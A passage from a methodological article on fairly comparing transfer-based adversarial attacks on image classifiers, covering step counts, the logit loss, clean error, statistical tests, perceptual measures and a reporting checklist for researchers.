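The step size may explain part of MIDI-FGSM's rise. Suya and colleagues set it to ε/40 for targeted attacks, or 0.4 levels, so 40 steps are just enough to move a pixel value by the full budget. If they kept that size in the longer runs, the later steps also let the attack correct early mistakes, and it might have reached 80% sooner with a larger step.

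Time-based rankings also depend on the machine, and Suya and colleagues acknowledge that running time is hard to standardise across hardware. They used batches of five so that every attack would fit into 11 GB of graphics memory. An attack that needs less memory could process more images at once, so its time per image in this test is probably longer than necessary. A paper can report both the gradient count, which other researchers can reproduce exactly, and the running time, which includes computation that the gradient count leaves out.

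### When do more steps help?

The two studies seem to disagree, since Zhao and colleagues advise stopping momentum attacks early and Suya and colleagues recommend running attacks until success levels off. They tested different things, though:

| Goal and victim | Attack | Effect of more steps |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, ordinary victims | MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM, PI-FGSM | Converge within about 10 steps, then level off or fall (Zhao and colleagues) |
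| Untargeted, adversarially trained Inception v3 | SMIMI-FGSM | Peaks at around 10 steps (Suya and colleagues) |
| Targeted, ordinary victims | MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM | Stay below 3% and eventually fall (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Targeted, DenseNet-201 | MIDI-FGSM | Rises from under 20% to nearly 80% (Suya and colleagues) |

The attack's goal explains part of the difference. An untargeted attack can succeed quickly because many directions lead out of the true class. A targeted attack takes longer because it has to build up features that other models associate with one particular class.

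The goal can't be the whole explanation, because targeted MI-FGSM doesn't benefit from more steps either. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) tested momentum, TIM and DIM in targeted attacks. DIM alone gave substantial transfer, while momentum or TIM alone barely changed the plain attack's poor results. They suggest that DIM helps because it draws a new random transformation at every step. Each extra step then uses a different version of the image, which makes overfitting to the surrogate harder, whereas momentum only steadies the direction the surrogate already gives.

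On this account, extra steps should help most when the goal is targeted and the attack keeps changing its input. All four rows of the table fit this, but none of these studies varied the goal, the victim and the attack separately. Suya and colleagues also attacked four surrogates at once, which may have made longer runs more useful.

An attacker can't find the best stopping point by watching the success rate or loss on the surrogates. In Suya and colleagues' tests, success on the surrogates reached 100% almost immediately, when success on the victims was still low. In the targeted attack on DenseNet-201, the surrogates' loss kept falling after success on the victim had begun to stagnate, somewhere between 500 and 750 seconds. In the untargeted attack on the adversarially trained victim, where the attacker tries to raise the loss, the surrogates' loss kept rising long after success on the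 victim had peaked.

### Targeted baselines stopped too early

Until 2020, papers commonly ran targeted attacks for 20 steps or fewer, as was usual in untargeted work. Several concluded from such tests that simple iterative attacks could hardly transfer when the target label was fixed. Zhao, Liu and Larson showed that the attacks hadn't converged, and that BIM combined with momentum, TIM and DIM did surprisingly well when it ran longer. Comparing attacks before they converge mostly measures how fast they progress early on. The finding has since become standard, and both *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) and *Everywhere Attack* (2025) repeat it.

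*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports how targeted success changes when the Logit attack, combined with momentum, TIM and DIM, runs for 20, 100 and 300 steps. On one pair of surrogate and victim, the success rate rose from 31.4% to 64.0% and then 71.8%. On a much harder pair, it rose from 3.1% to 8.6% and then 10.9%. Both rates were still climbing between 100 and 300 steps, so an attack may not have converged even after 300.

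The Logit attack comes from Zhao, Liu and Larson, who also changed the loss. For a target class t with raw score zₜ and probability pₜ, the two losses and their slopes are

cross-entropy: J = −log pₜ, ∂J/∂zₜ = pₜ − 1

logit loss: J = −zₜ, ∂J/∂zₜ = −1

As the surrogate becomes confident in the target class, pₜ approaches 1 and the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target logit approaches 0, reaching −0.01 at pₜ = 0.99. The slope of the logit loss does not shrink. Zhao, Liu and Larson conclude that this is why attacks using the logit loss keep improving with more steps.

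That can't be the full explanation for an attack that takes sign steps, because the sign discards the gradient's size. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

∇J = −(1 − pₜ) · ( ∇zₜ − Σⱼ wⱼ∇zⱼ ), where wⱼ = pⱼ / (1 − pₜ) for each class j other than t

The factor 1 − pₜ scales every entry of the gradient equally, so it doesn't affect a sign step until the gradient rounds to zero. The remaining difference between the two losses is the direction of their gradients, because the cross-entropy loss raises the target's score relative to a weighted average of its rivals' scores, while the logit loss raises the target's score alone. Zhao, Liu and Larson also found that Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, which subtracts the strongest rival's score, did consistently worse than the logit loss. This result fits an explanation based on direction.

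In either case, a new targeted loss needs a baseline that uses the logit loss and runs for enough steps. Beating a baseline that runs 20 steps with cross-entropy would show very little.

### Where targeted attacks stand now

The next table shows the targeted results from Wang and colleagues, averaged over seven ordinary victim models, excluding ResNet-50. It lists HGD separately from the other four defences because most attacks do far better against it. M3D is a trained generator, while the other attacks alter each image over 300 steps.

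| Attack | ResNet-50 | Seven ordinary victims | HGD | Best result on the other four defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 100.0% | 77.6% | 86.8% | 2.9% |
| M3D | 88.5% | 61.9% | 80.2% | 3.5% |
| Everywhere | 99.8% | 54.0% | 56.3% | 2.1% |
| CFM | 99.1% | 47.6% | 54.2% | 0.8% |
| OPS | 84.4% | 23.7% | 70.0% | 48.8% |
| Logit | 57.2% | 14.6% | 32.6% | 0.1% |

Targeted transfer between ordinary models is therefore no longer rare, but most of these attacks almost always fail against adversarial training, randomised smoothing, NRP and DiffPure. OPS is the exception, succeeding 36% to 49% of the time against those four defences. It also does better against every defence than against any of the seven ordinary victims. The other attacks show such a different pattern that OPS is worth rerunning before anyone uses it as a baseline.

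The Logit row needs checking too. After 300 steps with full access to the surrogate, an attack should produce the chosen label on nearly every image, as L2T, Everywhere and CFM do. Logit reaches only 57.2% on its own surrogate, less than the 71.8% that *Logit Margin Matters* reports on a victim. The gap could come from differences in the models and added transformations, or from poor settings. A researcher who gets a result like this for a targeted baseline should check the step size, the loss and the clipping for mistakes before using it in a comparison.

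These results rank complete attacks but don't show how much of each attack's performance comes from extra computation. A simpler attack might close some of the gap to L2T if it used the same number of gradients.

### A procedure for equal effort

The most common imbalance may be that researchers try many settings for their own attack but run the baseline once, with the defaults from its original paper. This difference never appears in a results table. The following procedure limits it and the problems above.

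1. **Tune both attacks equally.** If the new attack gets 30 trial settings, the baseline gets 30 as well. For BIM, the trials can cover the step size and the number of steps. For MI-FGSM they can also cover the decay factor, and for DIM the number of copies and the amount of resizing.

2. **Tune on separate images and separate victims.** An attacker who makes no queries can't adjust the settings to the victim, so choosing them by their success on the test victims uses information that the attacker wouldn't have. The researcher can tune on 500 images with two or three models, then test on other images and other models. If the test victims include adversarially trained models, the tuning victims should too, because the best number of steps may be much lower for them.

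3. **Plot the curve on the tuning victims.** The horizontal axis should show gradient evaluations, so that an attack with 20 copies per step gets no free computation. The plot should run well past the usual stopping point, to at least 100 steps for untargeted attacks and several hundred for targeted ones. Running times from a single machine belong beside it, along with any training cost.

4. **Choose the stopping rule before testing.** One workable rule is to stop each attack where its average success on the tuning victims was highest, up to a fixed limit on gradients. This lets MI-FGSM stop after ten steps and a targeted DIM attack continue for 300. If the claim is about efficiency, the paper also needs the success rates at one or two smaller limits that both attacks share.

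5. **Report the result at the chosen step, even if another step did better on the test victims.** In Suya and colleagues' longer runs, MIDI-FGSM's targeted success fluctuated between 70% and 80%. Picking the best point for one attack and the last point for another could create a gap of up to 10 points between two attacks that perform equally well.

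## Reading and reporting the success rates

In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the adversarially trained victim AT mislabels 40.0% of FGSM images, 39.7% of BIM images and 40.6% of MI-FGSM images. These scores are almost useless for comparing the attacks, because AT would probably get most of the mislabeled images wrong without any attack.

### Clean error

Wang and colleagues count every altered image with a wrong final label as a success, and their tables have no row for unaltered images. The other scores still give a good estimate of AT's error rate on unaltered images. Of the 27 gradient-based attacks in the benchmark, 12 score between 39.7% and 40.8% on AT, but between 36.5% and 72.6% on VGG-16. The lowest untargeted score of any attack on AT is 38.4%.

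Zhao and colleagues do report results on clean images, and these show the same effect directly. Their two victim models adversarially trained under an L∞ budget misclassify 22.2% and 18.6% of unaltered images. BIM, which they call PGD, has success rates of 22.1% and 18.6%, so it adds no measurable error.

AT's clean error is therefore probably in the high thirties. Confirming this would require running the model on the 1,000 unaltered images, because its accuracy on the whole of ImageNet is measured on a different sample.

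If the clean error is c and the victim's ordinary mistakes all stay mistakes, a raw success rate R corresponds to a rate of

(R − c) / (1 − c)

on the images that the victim first classified correctly. With c = 38%, AT starts with 620 correct images. FGSM fools it on 20 of them, BIM on 17 and MI-FGSM on 26, which gives 3.2%, 2.7% and 4.2%. So clean error would explain why the three scores are so high, but they are close together because all three attacks barely affect this victim.

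The formula fails when an attack turns mistakes into correct answers. In Zhao and colleagues' results, a victim protected by the purifier NRP misclassifies 9.8% of unaltered images but only 2.0% of those altered by GAP, a trained generator, so subtracting would give a negative success rate. It is safer to filter the images separately for each victim, as described earlier, and to report the clean error and the number of images that remain.

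### Sampling error

BIM fools VGG-16 on 36.5% of 1,000 images in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. A different 1,000 images would give a slightly different rate. The usual 95% margin for a success rate p on N images is

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / N )

or 3.0 points here. With 5,000 images it would be 1.3 points, and with 100 images 9.4 points.

Zhao and colleagues could test only 100 images per attack on Google Cloud Vision, where BIM scored 55%, MI-FGSM 61% and DIM 65%. If they drew the images separately for each attack, the 95% margin of error on the 6-point gap between BIM and MI-FGSM is about 14 points. The sample is too small to rank these three attacks, but it is large enough to show that the generator GAPF, at 94%, beats them all.

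When two attacks run on the same images, comparing them image by image is usually more precise than comparing two separate margins. Images on which both attacks succeed, or both fail, carry no information about which attack is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the others. If A alone succeeds on b images and B alone on c, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 corresponds to p < 0.05. In both of these invented cases, A fools the victim on 385 of 1,000 images and B on 365:

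| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both attacks succeed | 325 | 255 |
| Only A succeeds | 60 | 130 |
| Only B succeeds | 40 | 110 |
| Both fail | 575 | 505 |
| McNemar statistic | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| p-value | about 0.05 | about 0.2 |
| 95% interval for A's lead | 0.0 to 4.0 points | −1.0 to 5.0 points |

A leads by 2 points in each case, but the evidence is stronger in the first, where the attacks disagree on fewer images. Even there, the evidence is borderline. An exact test gives p = 0.057, which is the probability that 100 fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40.

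Published tables rarely include b and c, but a reader can still put limits on them. If the attacks succeed on n₁ and n₂ of N images, the number of images on which only one succeeds is at least |n₁ − n₂| and at most the smaller of n₁ + n₂ and 2N − n₁ − n₂. Applied to Wang and colleagues' figures, this gives:

| Comparison | Gap | Possible McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM over BIM on VGG-16 | 18.1 points | 36 to 181 |
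| MI-FGSM over FGSM on VGG-16 | 3.3 points | 1.2 to 33 |
| FGSM over BIM on AT | 0.3 points | 0.01 to 3.0 |

FGSM's lead on VGG-16 is statistically significant no matter how many images both attacks fool, and its lead on AT can't be significant whatever the overlap. Momentum's 3.3-point lead over FGSM could be significant or not depending on the overlap, so the results for individual images are needed to decide. It takes almost no effort to publish them as a table with one row per image, one column for each pair of attack and victim, and the predicted label in each cell.

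A paper that compares its attack with ten baselines on twelve victims makes 120 comparisons. About six would reach p < 0.05 by chance even if no attack differed from any other. A better approach is to name one main comparison in advance, such as the average gap over the victims, and use a bootstrap to estimate its uncertainty. The researcher repeatedly draws 1,000 images with replacement from the original 1,000, keeps all results for an image together, and recomputes the gap each time. The middle 95% of those gaps forms the interval. It reflects uncertainty from the choice of images, but not from the choice of surrogate or victims, which can matter much more.

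Attacks with random steps add another source of variation. Zhao and colleagues repeated their experiments five times on 1,000 images. Sixteen of their 23 attacks gave identical results each time because they involve no randomness, and the other seven had standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.3 points. The scores of the 16 attacks without randomness still have sampling error, since new images would change them. The researchers also note that none of the 23 original papers included statistical analysis.

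### Points, ratios and ceilings

The benefit of momentum looks quite different depending on how a paper expresses it. These are Wang and colleagues' rates for BIM and MI-FGSM:

| Model | BIM | MI-FGSM | Gain in points | Ratio of successes | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 36.5% | 57.9% | 21.4 | 1.6 | 34% |
| HGD | 5.9% | 17.9% | 12.0 | 3.0 | 13% |
| ViT | 7.5% | 14.5% | 7.0 | 1.9 | 8% |
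| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 99.6% | 99.9% | 0.3 | 1.0 | 75% |

Momentum helps most on VGG-16 when measured in percentage points, on HGD when measured by the ratio of success rates, and on the surrogate when measured by the proportional reduction in failures. The reduction on the surrogate amounts to three images out of 1,000. "Triples the success rate" and "removes three quarters of failures" both accurately describe small changes, so the success rates with and without momentum should always appear beside them.

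Gains in percentage points are also not comparable between easy and hard victims. If the images' distances from the victim's decision boundary follow a normal distribution, a better attack might move every image half a standard deviation further towards the boundary. This would raise a success rate of 50% to 69%, a gain of 19 points, but it would raise a rate of 2% only to 6% and a rate of 94% only to 98%, gains of about 4 points each.

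Clean error distorts the ratio between two success rates more than the gap between them. On DiffPure, Zhao and colleagues measured 13.1% for BIM and 21.4% for MI-FGSM, a ratio of 1.6. Subtracting the clean error of 8.3% leaves 4.8% and 13.1%, a ratio of 2.7, while the gap in points stays the same.

When a benchmark reports the victim's accuracy under attack, subtracting it from 100% gives the attack's success rate only if the victim classified every image correctly before the attack. Relative changes in accuracy can also mislead. For a victim that started at 100%, a drop in accuracy under attack from 95% to 90% is a fall of only about 5%, but the attack's success rate has doubled from 5% to 10%.

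A victim model is no use for comparing attacks when their success rates on it are all near 100%. One of the defences that Zhao and colleagues tested, BDR, reduces the number of brightness levels in the image. Their results show a success rate of exactly 100.0% against BDR in 12 of 25 rows, including those for BIM and DIM, although these two attacks are 19 points apart on DenseNet-121. Including BDR in an average would shrink that gap without adding any information.

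### Averages over a chosen set of victims

An average depends on who is in it, quite apart from the question of whether to count the surrogate. DIM and TIM, the resizing and shifting transformations, compare as follows in Wang and colleagues' benchmark:

| Victims | DIM | TIM |
|---|---|---|
| Seven ordinary networks | 50.9% | 31.1% |
| Five defences | 38.1% | 37.7% |
| Four defences, without HGD | 37.1% | 40.8% |

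DIM leads by 20 points, barely leads, or does not lead at all, depending on the comparison. A paper on TIM could honestly report an average over four defences that puts TIM ahead, and readers would have no reason to suspect that a fifth would reverse the order.

Zhao and colleagues found even larger reversals between individual defences. Look-ahead PI-FGSM fools NRP on 93.3% of images and DiffPure on 20.4%, while the generator CDA fools them on 3.9% and 62.0%. They attribute this to the perturbations each defence learned to remove. NRP was trained on smooth, object-like perturbations similar to those that generators produce, while DiffPure adds and removes fine-grained noise. PI-FGSM's average across the two defences is much higher, but an attacker who faces DiffPure would do better with CDA.

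A paper should therefore report each attack's score on every victim model tested. If an average is needed, the authors should choose which victim models to include before running the attacks.

### Visible change at the same budget

Images from attacks that respect the same L∞ budget can look very different. Zhao and colleagues compared images from their attacks using five measures, with BIM as the reference. PSNR, in decibels, falls as the root-mean-square change grows:

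PSNR = 20 · log₁₀( 255 / root-mean-square change )

SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. ΔE measures perceived colour difference, and LPIPS measures the distance between the two images' features in a neural network. FID compares the features of the whole set of altered images with those of the originals. Higher is better for PSNR and SSIM, and lower is better for ΔE, LPIPS and FID.

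The table shows five attacks at 16/255 with a ResNet-50 surrogate. The second column gives the PSNR converted back into brightness levels. This conversion is approximate if the published PSNR is an average over images. RFA here means BIM run on an adversarially trained surrogate.

| Attack | Root-mean-square change | PSNR | SSIM | ΔE | LPIPS | FID | Success on DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
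| BIM | 10.0 levels | 28.1 | 0.714 | 0.662 | 0.175 | 34 | 79.6% |
| DIM | 10.2 levels | 28.0 | 0.713 | 0.666 | 0.176 | 66 | 99.0% |
| MI-FGSM | 14.6 levels | 24.9 | 0.576 | 0.901 | 0.290 | 48 | 85.7% |
| RFA | 15.1 levels | 24.5 | 0.751 | 0.906 | 0.226 | 60 | 77.7% |
| CDA | 15.7 levels | 24.2 | 0.605 | 1.022 | 0.337 | 1,099 | 99.2% |

Zhao and colleagues did not test FGSM. FGSM moves nearly every value by 16 levels, so its PSNR at this budget would be about 24.0, lower than that of every attack in the table.

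MI-FGSM changes the image by nearly 50% more than BIM and is worse on all five measures. This supports the earlier suspicion that part of momentum's benefit comes from using more of the budget, though this is unlikely to explain all of it. At 8/255, MI-FGSM's perturbations are only about a fifth larger than BIM's (6.3 levels against 5.3), yet it gains 13 points on DenseNet-121, compared with 6 points at 16/255.

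DIM gains 19 points over BIM with almost no change in four of the five measures, though FID gets worse. On this evidence, DIM's advantage over BIM comes from better directions. This also makes DIM a more demanding baseline than MI-FGSM for any attack presented as hard to see.

The measures also rank the attacks differently. RFA has the highest SSIM in the table and nearly the lowest PSNR. Zhao and colleagues think this is because its perturbations are smooth and leave the structure of the picture mostly intact. A researcher who picked the measure after seeing the results could present RFA as either less visible than BIM or much more visible.

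Ten graduate students familiar with adversarial examples judged 3,000 pairs of altered images made from ten photographs, choosing the better-looking image in each pair or calling the two similar. The generators' images did worst in these comparisons. However, ten photographs are a small sample, and comparing two altered versions side by side is a different task from looking at one image with no reason to be suspicious.

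An attack can also be detectable even when people can't see it in the image. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 24 attacks had produced an image, and it was right 60% of the time, compared with 4% for random guessing. Victim models labelled almost all of CDA's images "harp", so an operator could detect that attack by noticing a sudden run of that label.

If researchers claim only a higher success rate within an L∞ budget, they can probably report just the root-mean-square change and one perceptual measure alongside it. To support a claim about stealth, they need more evidence. For example, they can run each attack at several budgets and plot success rate against LPIPS, so that readers can compare the attacks at equal visibility.

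### Copied baseline scores

Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper saves a run, but it can create a large false gain. Wang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both attacked the defences HGD and NRP with a budget of 16/255 and, for BIM and MI-FGSM, a ResNet-50 surrogate:

| Attack and defence | Zhao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BIM on HGD | 84.5% | 5.9% |
| MI-FGSM on HGD | 87.5% | 17.9% |
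| BIM on NRP | 78.9% | 42.3% |
| MI-FGSM on NRP | 49.4% | 58.5% |
| CDA on NRP | 3.9% | 70.8% |

(Wang and colleagues list CDA as CDTP.) Suppose a new attack scores 50% on HGD in a set-up like Zhao and colleagues'. If BIM's score is copied from the other study, the new attack appears to beat BIM by 44 points, but in a direct comparison it would lose by about 35. On NRP, even the ranking of BIM and MI-FGSM depends on the study.

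One likely reason is that the two studies put different classifiers behind these purifiers. If the classifier is a ResNet-50 like the surrogate, the attack is much easier. The images, the numbers of steps and the training of the generator could also contribute, and the name of a defence doesn't specify any of these details.

Before running a baseline in a new set-up, the researcher should reproduce a known score. BIM from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 is a convenient choice, since Wang and colleagues give its settings and have released their code. It helps to check the numbers in order:

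1. The clean error of both models. If it differs from what the original code gives, the weights or the preprocessing are wrong.
2. The success rate on the surrogate, 99.6% in this case. If it is clearly lower, the likely causes are the loss, the step size or the clipping.
3. The success rate on the victim, 36.5%. If only this one differs, the victim's weights or preprocessing are the first suspects.

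A reproduction of a BIM result on the same images should match the original to within a few images, because BIM has no random component and there is no sampling error. A 3-point difference would be far too large for a reproduction, though it would be well within the margin of error for a new set of images.

Wang and colleagues recommend loading torchvision's updated weights with the setting "DEFAULT". The weights this setting loads can change between versions of the library, so a paper should give their explicit name instead.

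Once the researcher has reproduced the known score, they can rerun the baseline on the new images and victim models. If an old attack has no working code, the researcher can still report its published score, but in a separate column, with its source and settings and without a calculated gain.

### A reporting checklist

A paper that compares a new attack with FGSM, BIM or another baseline should report:

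- the claim, and the one comparison that tests it, chosen before the final run
- the images, the number of them, and any filter, with a list of file names
- the exact weights and preprocessing of every surrogate and victim
- the budget, step size, number of steps, decay factor, starting point and number of input copies for every attack
- gradient evaluations per image, running time, and how many settings the authors tried for each attack
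- each victim's clean error, and success rates on the images it first classified correctly
- a separate score for every victim, with the surrogate outside any average
- both success rates next to every gain or ratio
- a paired test or interval for the main comparison, and the spread over several runs if an attack is random
- the largest change to any pixel value after saving, the root-mean-square change, and at least one perceptual measure
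- one published baseline score that the authors' code reproduces, with both numbers
- the saved images or the predicted label for every image, so that others can run comparisons the authors left out
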